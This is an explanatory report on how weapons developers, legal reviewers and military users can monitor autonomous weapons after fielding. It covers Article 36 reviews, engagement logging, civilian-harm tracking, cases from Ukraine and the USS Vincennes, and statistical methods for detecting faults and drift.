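# How Developers, Legal Reviewers and Users Can Monitor Autonomous Weapons After Fielding

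## The three parties and the limits of review before fielding

Post-deployment monitoring of autonomous weapons means finding out how these weapons behave in war once forces have them, and acting on the findings. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. States that have joined the relevant treaty must check whether a new weapon is legal before they field it (issue it to forces for operational use). The check relies on trials, the manufacturer's documents and a forecast of how soldiers will use the weapon. The forecast can be wrong, and the people who notice often did not make it and cannot correct the weapon.

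In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) renewed an earlier call for bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons. The ICRC warned that armed forces already use these weapons and are using them in a broader range of environments, which raises the risk to civilians (Al-Monitor, 2026).

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The ICRC is a humanitarian organisation that promotes international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Its March 2026 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, defines a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, readings from its own sensors trigger the strike. The sensors measure something such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal. The weapon compares the reading with a stored "target profile" (the infrared signature of a type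 of tank, for example) and attacks if they match. The person who switched the weapon on does not choose the particular object it hits, and probably will not know beforehand exactly when or where it will strike.

A weapon can meet this definition without artificial intelligence. A landmine meets it in a crude way, and so do the automatic guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. Apart from mines, most autonomous weapons now in service attack missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians, under the supervision of an operator who can stop the attack. The ICRC worries that armed forces are loosening those limits.

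A person picks the target of a remotely piloted weapon and directs the weapon onto it, even if software steadies the flight or keeps a lock on that target. Software that only advises, called a decision support system, sorts images or recommends targets and leaves the decision to fire to a person. A drone that loses its radio link to jamming may go on flying by camera. That alone does not make it autonomous, because an operator may still have selected the target (Outlook India, 2026). Some weapons have an autonomous mode among others, so the same drone can be remotely piloted at one time and autonomous at another.

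### What a legal review decides

A legal review is a state's assessment of whether international law would forbid a weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined it to make this assessment when they study, develop, buy or adopt a new weapon. The article prescribes no procedure, and each state runs its own review. The United States has not joined the protocol but has reviewed weapons under its own policy since before the treaty existed.

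The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, lists the three questions on which American reviews focus. Does the weapon's design cause unnecessary suffering? Is the weapon inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires? Does it belong to a category that is already prohibited? *The weapon that changes after you field it*, an article for weapons makers from the English barristers' chambers Pump Court Chambers, adds two considerations to these, which are severe and lasting damage to the natural environment and any foreseeable change in the law that might affect the weapon.

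The hard question in reviewing an autonomous weapon is whether it is indiscriminate. With a rifle, the reviewer can leave it to the shooter to distinguish soldiers from civilians. An autonomous weapon does part of that sorting itself, so the reviewer has to examine whether the target profile describes military objectives, how accurately the sensors detect it, how reliably the software acts on a match, and how accurately the strike lands. The ICRC concludes that the reviewer must be able to understand, predict and explain the weapon's behaviour. It likens using a weapon that nobody can understand in this way to blind firing.

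The reviewer makes this judgement for the weapon's "normal or expected" circumstances of use, so the approval depends on a forecast of those circumstances.

A review can also approve a weapon with conditions. According to McKee and Colclough, American reviewers also assess restrictions on a weapon's use, and may recommend training, doctrine or rules of engagement to go with it. The ICRC thinks that a rigorous review of an autonomous weapon should already lead to many of the limits it wants in a treaty. Those include limits on the types of target, the area and duration of an operation and the number of strikes, a ban on use where civilians are present, and a requirement that an operator be able to step in and switch the weapon off. A weapon's approved conditions of use are the targets, places, times and safeguards for which a review found it lawful. For example, approval to attack warships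 on the open sea does not cover using the same weapon in a harbour full of ferries.

### Who knows what

The developer is the company or state laboratory that designs, trains, tests and updates the weapon. Its engineers know which images were in the training data, which trials the weapon failed and what changed between software versions. Pump Court Chambers, which has a commercial interest in advising developers, tells them that a state's reviewers "cannot do their job without you". The claim is right, because a lawyer cannot work out from a finished weapon what its makers trained it on.

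The legal reviewer is the state lawyer or committee that decides whether, and under what conditions, a weapon can lawfully be used. In the US Army this is normally the National Security Law Division of the Judge Advocate General. The reviewer knows which assumptions the approval depends on, and developers and users generally don't. For example, an engineer who sees the rate of false recognitions rise from one in a hundred to three in a hundred cannot tell from the test data whether the approval still holds. The rise may matter little if the reviewer approved the weapon only for areas without civilians, but the approval may no longer hold if it relied on the original error rate.

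Users are the operators, commanders and military legal advisers who employ the weapon. They know when and where they launched it, what the enemy was doing that week, which civilians were nearby, and sometimes what the weapon hit. A pilot steering a drone by video usually watches the target until the last moments, but someone who launches an autonomous weapon without a video link may have to inspect the site afterwards to learn what it hit.

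### Why evidence from before fielding goes out of date

Some situations never come up in testing. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an armed force tests an autonomous drone at length, taking account of the clothes people in the region typically wear. During a month-long operation, the drones still kill several local civilians because a traditional clothing pattern triggers a false recognition when seen from one specific angle, which nobody had tested. The platoon commanders could not have known about the problem, and the authority that issued the drone had not found it. Kwik accepts that all of them had probably met their legal duties.

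The case shows that such a failure is possible but gives little evidence of how common it would be. Still, the reasoning behind it is hard to dispute, because a battlefield presents an almost infinite range of inputs and no test programme covers them all. Kwik's main complaint is about what happens after the first failure. The first deaths may be a genuine accident, but later deaths from the same cause are harder to excuse because by then somebody has information that could prevent them.

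Other evidence is sound when the testers gather it but later becomes outdated. At a symposium in May 2025, lawyers and technical experts discussed a scenario in which the enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the sensors of autonomous weapons stop recognising them as military objectives. The weapon has not changed since it passed its tests, but the results no longer describe how it performs. This is an example of drift, a change in performance that occurs because the operating environment no longer resembles the training or test data. A first snowfall might also cause drift, but an enemy can cause it faster and deliberately. The ICRC lists hacking, the feeding of false signals to sensors, and other deceptions among the reasons why autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

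The software also changes as developers retrain and patch it. Pump Court Chambers expects the single review at adoption to become a series of reviews paced by the developer's release schedule. Some weapons may also learn in the field, where their software changes its own behaviour using data gathered after fielding, so nobody has tested the version in use.

These causes can lead to one another. In the tyre scenario, the enemy's trick makes a software update necessary, and McKee and Colclough write that forces sometimes need such updates within hours. Missed tanks are a military problem, but hurried retraining that teaches the weapon to accept odder-looking vehicles as tanks could also endanger civilians.

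Official positions partly address when a software change requires a new legal review. The ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again if a change affects how it selects or engages targets. Under US Army policy, the original legal opinion becomes invalid if soldiers substantially change a fielded weapon's intended use or anticipated effects. It is unsettled how large a change must be to require a new review, and how far Article 36 itself applies after fielding.

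### The loop in six steps

Monitoring has to get what each party knows to whoever can act on it. It has six steps, which Kwik's clothing case can illustrate.

1. Record. The user keeps data on each engagement: the place and time, what the sensors registered, what the weapon hit. Information leaves the weapon and the unit that launched it, and goes to the developer and to whoever collects incident reports for the force.
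2. Detect. Someone compares the reports and finds a fault. A single platoon sees one dead civilian and may put it down to bad luck. Reports from several platoons, side by side, point to the clothing. Information moves up from separate units to a place where analysts can pool it, and across to the developer, whose engineers can replay the sensor data.
3. Decide whether to re-review. The developer and the user send the finding to the legal reviewer, who judges whether the approval still holds or whether the weapon needs a re-review, a new legal review of a weapon that has already passed one.
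4. Restrict. Until someone has dealt with the fault, commanders narrow the weapon's use. They might keep the drone away from villages where people wear the pattern, or ground it. Information now runs downward, from the reviewer and senior commanders to every unit that has the drone, including units that have seen nothing go wrong.
5. Repair. The developer changes the weapon. For this the engineers need sensor data from the user, and from the reviewer a statement of what the weapon must be able to do to be lawful.
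6. Approve again. The developer passes the new version and its test results to the reviewer, who approves or refuses it and sends any new conditions of use to the user. Recording then starts afresh, on a weapon that is once more partly unknown.

The order is not rigid. A commander can ground a drone within minutes, long before any lawyer has seen the case.

Kwik proposes much the same cycle of reporting, analysis and adaptation as best practice rather than as a binding legal duty. Kwik writes that many of its elements already exist in military doctrine, and that the difficulty is carrying them out consistently under operational and logistical pressure.

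### Two reported cases from Ukraine

On 10 June 2026 the magazine New Scientist published an account by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian company Aero Center, of a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. Kokhanovskyy said Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to search a set area of the front in a mode the makers named "Terminator". The drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to full autonomy, according to the summary in Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian news report. They were to attack whatever their recognition software found there, and the operators had no video and no way to intervene. Afterwards the force sent piloted drones to inspect the area. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes the result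 as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

The claim comes from one man, a drone developer. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it, and officially Ukraine does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. Even if the account is true, an inspection from the air could count what lay on the ground but not establish which drone hit what, or what else the software had taken for a target.

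The other case has more evidence behind it. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. They killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48, and injured nine people, according to early reports. On 24 August The New York Times reported that the drone that killed the three had been fully autonomous. Meduza's *NYT* summary (2026) attributes that finding to Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who had examined wreckage. Russia has not publicly confirmed it.

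By their account, operators directed the drone to that gas station and left the final choice of target to software, which the developers had apparently trained to recognise propane tanks. The Insider reports that the drone failed to steer around a building near the station and exploded close by, without reaching the tanks. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

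If that is right, the recognition software may have worked as its makers intended, and three people died because the drone could not get past a building. A report that gave only the place and the number of dead would leave this out. Engineers can correct a flight path or retrain recognition software, but the legal reviewer and the commanders have to decide whether propane tanks at a civilian gas station belonged in the target profile.

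## What can be recorded when an autonomous weapon is used

Outsiders know about the Zaporizhzhia drone largely from its wreckage. The unit that launched it presumably had other evidence, such as the settings an operator entered, and the drone's computer held, at least briefly, the images it steered by. No single record shows both why an autonomous weapon attacked and whom it hit. A log inside the weapon can show why it attacked, but someone usually has to look at the site to learn who was there.

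### Inside the weapon

The weapon's computer can make the most detailed record, a log kept as it works. The log could include the sensor input (camera frames or radar returns), the classification (the label the software gave the object), the confidence (a score for how well the input matched that label), the software version and the operator's settings. The developer decides at the design stage which of these the computer stores. The user has the log if the weapon comes back, but sometimes only the developer has the tools to read it.

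Kwik suggests that design standards could require military AI systems to log every input and the resulting output, and compares this to the recorders in airliners and in Aegis, an American naval combat system. In the clothing case, engineers could have used such a log to find the pattern and the angle, which incident reports alone would not have revealed. Automatic recording may also reduce subjectivity and collusion when a force investigates itself.

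If the computer can store only part of this, it should save the sensor input, because nobody can correct a label without it. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) describes a strike, directed by people, in which American forces attacked a fighting position in Ramadi, Iraq, in November 2015. Someone there had dragged an "unknown heavy object" into a building. A later review concluded that the object was a small person, whose appearance was consistent with a child standing next to an adult. Reviewers could not have corrected the label from a file containing only the words "heavy object".

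A log shows only what the weapon registered. If the software mistakes a tractor for a tank with a confidence of 0.94, the entry looks the same as one for a real tank. That score can be read as "right 94 times in 100" only if the developer has checked such scores against real outcomes in conditions like those of the engagement. False satellite-navigation signals can also corrupt the logged position.

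### At the launch station

The user's launch or control station can record who activated the weapon and when, the software version, the target profile, the permitted area and the time limit. It can also record any data the weapon sends back and any order to stop. These records survive the strike because they are stored at the station, not on the weapon. They show whether the operator kept to the approved conditions of use, which a reviewer needs to know before concluding that the software was at fault.

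The weakness of station records is that they cover a drone only while its radio link lasts. In the reported test near Bakhmut, the station could have recorded ten launches and ten sets of instructions, but not which drone attacked the truck.

### The tapes of the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a system that connects radar, computers and missile launchers. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire and turned the key; Aegis did not choose the target. The crew's account of the seven-minute encounter differs from the computers' records.

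Later that day the ship reported that it had engaged an Iranian F-14 fighter that was descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots and transmitting a military identification code. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially gave the public a similar account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists his claims that the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its normal air corridor.

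Two days after a US warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a courier left the ship with magnetic tapes from its radar, command and weapons computers. Analysts at a naval laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, copied almost everything on them. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reports that the tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily from take-off until the first missile hit it at 13,500 feet. It was flying at 383 knots, inside its air corridor. The ship's system had associated only one identification code with the airliner, 6760, which the airport tower had assigned before take-off in the mode that civilian aircraft use.

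The tapes also helped the investigators explain some of the crew's errors. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, and the airliner passed through that height as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile struck. The military code probably came from another aircraft. To read a code, an operator pointed a separate device at a certain distance from the ship and had to adjust that distance by hand as the aircraft approached. The recorded button presses showed that the operator had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used, and had kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The investigators inferred that the device was still pointing at the airport, where a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, found this plausible but noted that nobody could verify the source of the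 signal.

No one fully explained the reports that the aircraft was descending. A petty officer called them out over the ship's internal circuit, although his console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected. The investigators also thought he might have confused range with altitude, or that listeners might have mistaken his ranges for altitudes.

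Even this unusually good record was incomplete. The analysts could not extract data from the display system that the captain, his air-warfare adviser and the tactical action officer used, so they could not establish what those three did at their consoles. No other ship supplied data tapes, although sailors on the nearby USS Sides remembered a climbing aircraft with a civilian code. The investigators had to go through diplomatic channels to ask Iran for the airliner's flight recorder and wreckage.

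The tapes let the investigators conclude that the radar had worked and that the error arose between the consoles and the captain. Without them, the Navy would have had conflicting accounts from several crew members on the Vincennes, who described a descending fighter, and some on the Sides, who described an airliner. The investigators recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the identification device follow the selected aircraft. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

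When an autonomous weapon makes the final choice of target, investigators have no operator to interview about that choice. If the recognition software misidentified the target, the weapon's log will contain the wrong label, and investigators will need the image the software analyzed or evidence from the ground to discover the error.

### Looking at the target afterwards

Battle damage assessment is a force's check on what an attack achieved. Analysts on the user's side usually base it on aerial video or satellite images. It can show a burnt vehicle or a collapsed roof, but Kwik observes that most assessments focus on whether the attack met its military aim and whether the target needs another strike. They rarely cover harm to civilians.

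Operators can also misread the pictures. In November 2016 an American task force near Raqqa, Syria, hit a truck that had left a compound operators believed was an explosives factory. They saw what looked like secondary explosions, took these as proof that the truck carried explosives, and got approval to strike three buildings. A later review found that the apparent secondary explosions were the blast reflecting off a nearby building, and that the compound was more likely a cotton gin. A developer who used the first assessment to score recognition software would have counted the strike as a success.

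Civilian harm tracking, the systematic recording of suspected civilian deaths, injuries and damage, should fill this gap. Hathaway and Khan examined US tracking in Iraq and Syria, using more than 1,300 military assessments of alleged civilian casualties from airstrikes between September 2014 and January 2018. Khan had obtained the assessments by suing the Department of Defense. The military judged just over 200 allegations "credible", meaning that civilian casualties were more likely than not. It labelled about 1,100 "non-credible", which meant only that its investigators could not establish casualties to that standard.

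Investigators often had little evidence to work with. In March 2017 the American-led coalition struck four sites around Tabqa, Syria. Investigators had a minute of video from before and after the strike on one supposed headquarters, and less than two minutes for another. They had two minutes of video, partly obscured by heat and smoke, for a supposed weapons factory, and none for a police station. The coalition accepted that ten civilians had died at the two headquarters. It rejected the claims about the factory, which had previously been a bakery, and the police station, which had been a fire station, for "insufficient evidence", although photographs and videos of casualties from a bakery and a fire station were online.

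An equipment error left no video to review after a 2015 strike that killed four civilians in two Mosul homes. In the whole collection, American officials visited a site to gather evidence only once, after a strike on a Mosul building killed more than 100 civilians in March 2017.

Dependence on video also affects which deaths a military notices, because people inside buildings are much harder to see. More than half of the credible cases involved somebody who entered the camera's view between the weapon's release and its impact, but those cases accounted for only 10 percent of the civilian casualties the military acknowledged.

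Reporting by The New York Times, much of it by Khan, suggests what was missing from the files. Misidentification played a part in 4 percent of the cases that the military called credible, but it was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents at the casualty sites the newspaper visited. The military acknowledged dead or injured children in 27 percent of credible cases, compared with 62 percent in the newspaper's sample from the ground. These gaps do not give an exact error rate, because reporters could fully investigate only the sites where they could find the impact point and the survivors. But the gaps are large enough that a record of "no civilian harm observed" is weak evidence that a weapon selected the correct target.

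All of these strikes had human planners, who left intelligence files and often chat logs. An autonomous weapon may choose an object that nobody had studied beforehand, leaving investigators with even less to start from. A verified outcome is an engagement for which someone has established what the weapon actually hit, and establishing this takes deliberate work. Kwik accepts that detailed tracking after every attack may take scarce surveillance aircraft and analysts away from other tasks.

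### Witnesses, outside groups and wreckage

Residents, hospitals, journalists and monitoring groups hold much of the information that armed forces lack, including names, death certificates, photographs and memories of who was in a house when it was struck. Most of the assessments that Hathaway and Khan studied began with an allegation from Airwars, an organisation that collects reports of civilian harm. The military initially dismissed claims about an April 2015 strike on an electricity substation in East Mosul, which killed 18 civilians, but reversed its position after Khan's reporting.

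Outside observers can seldom tell which weapon struck, let alone whether its autonomous mode was on. To find out, someone has to match the observers' report to an accurate launch record. In the Tabqa case, the strike database held the correct location for only one of the targets. Fighting may also keep investigators away for months, and either side may spread false claims.

In practice, wreckage goes to whoever controls the ground where it lands. A camera, a processor and a missing or broken radio can show what a drone was able to do, but hardware alone seldom shows which mode was active. Serial numbers may identify the production batch, and recovered memory could reveal the software and perhaps the list of objects it recognised.

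The investigators at Zaporizhzhia also attributed the final choice of target to software. Establishing this would take recovered software, study of other drones of the same model, or footage of the flight, because a circuit board alone is not enough. This finding is therefore less certain than the fact that the drone carried equipment for autonomous flight.

The wreck is also in Ukrainian hands. Ukrainian specialists can study the drone's failure to get around the building, but they have a strong reason to keep useful details from the Russian engineers who could fix the problem.

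### Weapons that destroy their own records

A ship or a Patriot air-defence battery can carry a recorder that survives when its missiles explode, but an attack drone that explodes on its target usually destroys its own memory, including the last images before impact. If jamming has cut the drone's link, the control station receives no data from after that point. Lost links are one of the main reasons for letting a weapon choose targets on its own, so the engagements with the least human involvement are also likely to leave the least data.

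This skews the surviving evidence. Complete logs come from drones that returned without attacking, failed to explode or kept a good connection. A developer who studies only those will learn little about attacks under heavy jamming, where the software may behave differently.

To reduce the loss, a force can have the weapon transmit a short record after it selects a target and before it begins its final approach. A second drone can also watch from a distance, or inspect the site later as the piloted drones reportedly did near Bakhmut. Designers could put the memory in a hardened case, as in airliners, but the case would add weight to a small drone and someone would still have to recover it from enemy territory.

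### Weapons that report their own changes

If a weapon learns in the field, the version number on file no longer describes the software in use. In work published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen described research into automated testing that might address this. The weapon would report what it had learned and modified throughout its service life, so that the user could tell whether it might need a new legal review.

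Deciding what the report should contain is difficult. Learning changes a neural network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. A list of a million altered weights would mean nothing to a lawyer, and Kwik notes that modifying individual weights does not fundamentally alter an algorithm's behaviour. It would be more useful to store a fixed set of test cases on the weapon, rerun them after each round of learning, and report every answer that had changed. For example, the report might record that the weapon did not classify a particular lorry as a rocket launcher last week but does today.

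A weapon that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle gets better at its existing task and may create no new danger to civilians. If it learns to fire when civilians are closer than before, the legal reviewer needs to know. The test cases therefore have to cover the decision to attack as well as object recognition. The reports must also identify each weapon individually, because drones that learn from different battles may come to behave differently.

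Self-reporting would not have revealed the fault in Kwik's clothing case, because the drones' software had not changed and the fault predated fielding. A weapon that reports changes in its outputs on stored tests can still miss errors that no test covers. Finding those errors requires engagement records and someone to check what the weapon hit.

### A minimum record and its price

A small attack drone often could not send or save every input, although logging them all would be ideal. A more modest goal is to keep the following record for each engagement. Most of it can be recorded before the weapon reaches its target.

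| What to keep | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Weapon's serial number, software version and any changes it has learned | Launch station, before launch |
| Who activated it, when and where, with the target profile, permitted area and time limit | Launch station |
| Route and state of the radio link, up to the last message | Launch station |
| Time, position, classification, confidence and second-likeliest classification at target selection | Weapon, sent before impact |
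| The image or sensor reading that triggered the attack, and one from a few seconds earlier | Weapon, sent before impact |
| Any attempt to stop the attack, and what happened | Launch station and weapon |
| What the weapon hit, how anyone knows, and who was harmed | Later inspection, harm tracking and outside reports |

The last row must allow the answer "unknown". If a form offers only "target destroyed" and "target missed", a tired unit that does not know what happened will pick one anyway, and analysts who later pool the reports will count that guess as a verified outcome.

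Bandwidth limits what the weapon can send. A drone that selects a target 300 metres away and dives at 100 kilometres an hour has about 11 seconds to transmit. If the text takes one kilobyte and each of the two compressed images takes 50, the total is 101 kilobytes, which a link of 100 kilobits per second can carry in about eight seconds. At a tenth of that speed, the text would arrive in less than a second, but the images would not arrive in time. These sizes are illustrative, but they suggest sending the text first and the triggering image next. Under complete jamming nothing gets through, and the force must rely on a second drone or on memory recovered from the weapon. Transmitting can also reveal the weapon's position.

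An enemy who captures a weapon may read any log stored on board and learn the launch point, the route and which objects the software accepts as targets. The enemy could then use that knowledge to disguise its vehicles. Encryption reduces this risk if the weapon carries only the key that encrypts the log and the key that decrypts it stays at home. However, much of the danger exists even without a log, because an enemy who recovers a working drone can show it pictures and see what it recognises.

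Secrecy is a harder problem to solve through engineering. The published US Department of Defense investigation of Flight 655 has blank brackets throughout, and most of its section on the rules of engagement is missing. Sensor images can reveal a camera's range, and launch times can reveal a unit's habits. A force could store the record in parts, so that an engineer receives the images and software data without the unit's location, and a civilian harm investigator receives the time and place of impact without the target profile. The legal reviewer needs the whole record, and any wider access will depend on who owns the data.

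## How scattered reports become evidence of a fault

In Kwik's hypothetical drone case, each platoon could take the deaths it saw for an accident, although the platoons together had the evidence of a fault. Kwik notes that isolated failures are common in all kinds of military equipment and don't usually make a commander doubt a weapon. That is sensible for most equipment, since a jammed rifle in one platoon has little bearing on the rifles in another. But drones that run the same recognition software are prone to the same mistakes, so an error in one platoon is evidence about the drones in all of them.

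### Reports between units and up the chain

In horizontal reporting, units share incident reports with other units at the same level, such as neighbouring platoons. In vertical reporting, they send the reports to higher commanders, who pass them on to the legal reviewer and the developer.

Kwik thinks commanders who saw one another's reports could have linked the deaths to the local population before the month ended, which would have been enough to justify restricting the drones. Finding the exact trigger requires engineers who have the sensor images, and only vertical reporting reaches those engineers.

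Analysts need to compare both kinds of report with the total number of engagements. Nine wrong strikes is a rate of 3% in 300 engagements but 0.3% in 3,000, and a force that collects only incident reports cannot calculate the rate. Units therefore have to report uneventful engagements too, which is easy to neglect in a busy week. They also need a shared vocabulary. If one platoon writes "adult male" and another writes "man in local dress", a search for clothing will find only the second report.

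### What ten units can detect

Suppose a legal review approved a drone on the assumption that it misidentifies its target in 1 percent of engagements, but in one region the true rate is 3 percent. Ten units there make 30 engagements each in a month, and the force establishes what the drone hit in 20 percent of those engagements. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any weapon.

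Each unit has six verified outcomes. The chance that all six are correct is 0.97⁶, or 83 percent, so a unit has about a 17 percent chance of seeing any error. Most of the ten commanders would honestly report that the drone works.

The binomial formula gives the chance of any particular number of errors. With *n* verified outcomes and an error rate of *p*, the chance of exactly *k* errors is

$$P(X=k)=\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

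where the bracketed term is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of *n*. Now pool the 60 verified outcomes from all ten units and raise an alarm at two errors. The chance of an alarm is one minus the chances of no error and of exactly one:

$$1-0.97^{60}-60\times 0.03\times 0.97^{59}=1-0.161-0.298=0.541$$

So pooling detects the problem about 54 percent of the time. Replacing 0.03 with 0.01 gives 0.121, so a drone performing exactly as the review assumed would still set off the alarm about 12 percent of the time. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

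| Verified outcomes | Errors that raise the alarm | Chance of an alarm if the true rate is 3% | Chance of a false alarm if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (one unit) | 1 | 17% | 6% |
| 60 (ten units, 20% verified) | 1 | 84% | 45% |
| 60 | 2 | 54% | 12% |
| 60 | 3 | 27% | 2% |
| 300 (ten units, all verified) | 7 | 80% | 3% |

The fairest way to measure the benefit of verification is to compare rules with similar false-alarm rates. When those rates are 2 or 3 percent, verifying every engagement raises the chance of detecting a fault from 27 to 80 percent. Pooling outcomes matters as much. If each of ten units applies the two-error rule to its own six outcomes, the chance that at least one raises an alarm is about 12 percent. Applying the rule to all 60 outcomes together raises the chance of an alarm to 54 percent.

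A force that ran the two-error check every month on a sound drone would have a 79 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It can tolerate that if each alarm only requires an engineer to spend a day looking at images, but if every alarm grounds the fleet, commanders will soon ignore the alarms.

Someone also has to set the threshold before the reports come in, because anyone who sets it afterwards can choose one that gives the result they want. Official guidance gives little help in setting it. According to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), a US government memorandum on buying AI requires continued monitoring after purchase but provides no baseline for recognising a shift or threshold for retraining.

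The formula assumes that every engagement carries the same risk and that errors are independent, but in war errors cluster. People may wear the patterned garment in some villages and not in others, so the real detection and false-alarm rates will differ from those in the table. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) similarly warns that a good overall success rate can hide severe local instability.

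Clusters can also help the analyst. Suppose the extra errors all come from the 30 of the 300 engagements that took place near those villages, making the error rate there about 21 percent. If six of the 30 are verified, the chance of seeing two or more errors is 37 percent, while a drone with a 1 percent error rate would produce that result about once in 700 tries. An analyst who groups the reports by village therefore needs very few cases. Trying too many groupings raises the risk of a false alarm, since 20 such comparisons on a sound drone would turn up a coincidence of this kind about 3 percent of the time.

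### When nobody has seen an error

A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if *n* verified outcomes contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. This limit is the error rate *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

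Sixty clean outcomes leave an upper bound of 5 percent, which does not rule out the 3 percent fault in the example. To support the review's assumption of 1 percent, the force would need about 300 outcomes with no errors. The shortcut is too rough for very small samples. For one unit's six clean outcomes, the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 39 percent, so that unit's experience is compatible with a drone that is wrong more than a third of the time.

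### Which engagements the force checks

Verified outcomes are rarely a random sample, although the reasoning so far has treated them as one. A force verifies the strikes it can see, which tend to be in open country, near its own lines and with a working radio link. Suppose half of the 300 engagements take place in open country, where the drone errs in 1 percent of them, and half in towns, where it errs in 5 percent. The overall error rate is still 3 percent. If the force verifies 35 percent of the strikes in open country and 5 percent of those in towns, it again has 60 outcomes. On average they contain 0.9 errors, so the estimated rate is 1.5 percent, half the true one.

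Complaints bias the estimate the other way. If reports from relatives lead the force to investigate eight of the nine wrong strikes, and it also checks 52 of the correct ones, the apparent error rate is 13 percent (8 of 60). The complaints are excellent evidence that errors happened, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

A force can correct for this if it knows how often it checks each kind of engagement. It counts each verified strike in open country as about three engagements (one divided by 0.35) and each one in a town as 20. On average, this brings the estimate back to 3 percent. The corrected estimate is imprecise, however, because the figure for towns is based on only seven or eight cases. The correction also cannot account for strikes that the force never checks, such as those under complete jamming. A better plan is to select some engagements at random each month, verify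 them however unremarkable they seem, and separately count the cases that began with a complaint.

Verification can be wrong. Reporters who visited strike sites in Iraq and Syria found misidentification far more often than the American military had from its own files. If checks miss half of all errors, a true error rate of 3 percent will look like 1.5 percent even in a perfect random sample. Hospitals also struggle with verification, even though their staff can follow up patients. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) reports that clinicians often check deployed AI tools by hand and only sporadically.

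### Watching for drift without knowing the outcomes

Because verified outcomes are scarce and late, developers also look for drift in the weapon's input data. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the field, separates methods that track errors, which need true outcomes, from methods that compare recent inputs with a reference set. Comparing inputs is useful for weapons because it needs no outcomes, and a drone may take in thousands of camera frames on a flight that ends in one strike or none. However, it may flag changes that do not harm the model's performance.

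*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines several forms of drift. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different, as they do after a first snowfall. In a label shift, the mix of objects changes. For example, an army withdraws and most of the lorries left on the road are civilian, so the same error rate per civilian lorry produces more wrong strikes. In a concept shift, the inputs look the same but the correct label has changed, as when soldiers start driving ordinary pickups. A monitor that compares pictures cannot detect a concept shift.

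*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how far recognition can fall. The team, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, ran a general-purpose vision model on 289 images of military vehicles cropped from three public videos from Ukraine. The model classified 81 percent of the vehicles correctly in one video, 88 percent in another and 45 percent in the third, which had poor picture quality. It had no special training for the task, so these figures do not describe any fielded weapon. Still, anyone who verified results only from the two clearer videos would have put the model's accuracy above 80 percent.

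In *Multiple Distribution Shift* (2025), Ngu, Taparia and colleagues trained software to find people, vehicles and other objects in simulated aerial images of a city. They trained it on clear-weather images, and 75 percent of its detections were correct when they tested it in clear weather. On three test sets that mixed rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves, only 35, 16 and 50 percent were correct. The team then used simple consistency rules, such as a rule that pedestrians and vehicles should not overlap, to discard many false detections. In the worst set, the rules raised the share of correct detections from 16 to 54 percent, while the share of real objects found fell from 14 to 13 percent. A rising count of broken rules might also signal drift with little extra computation, though the team did not test that.

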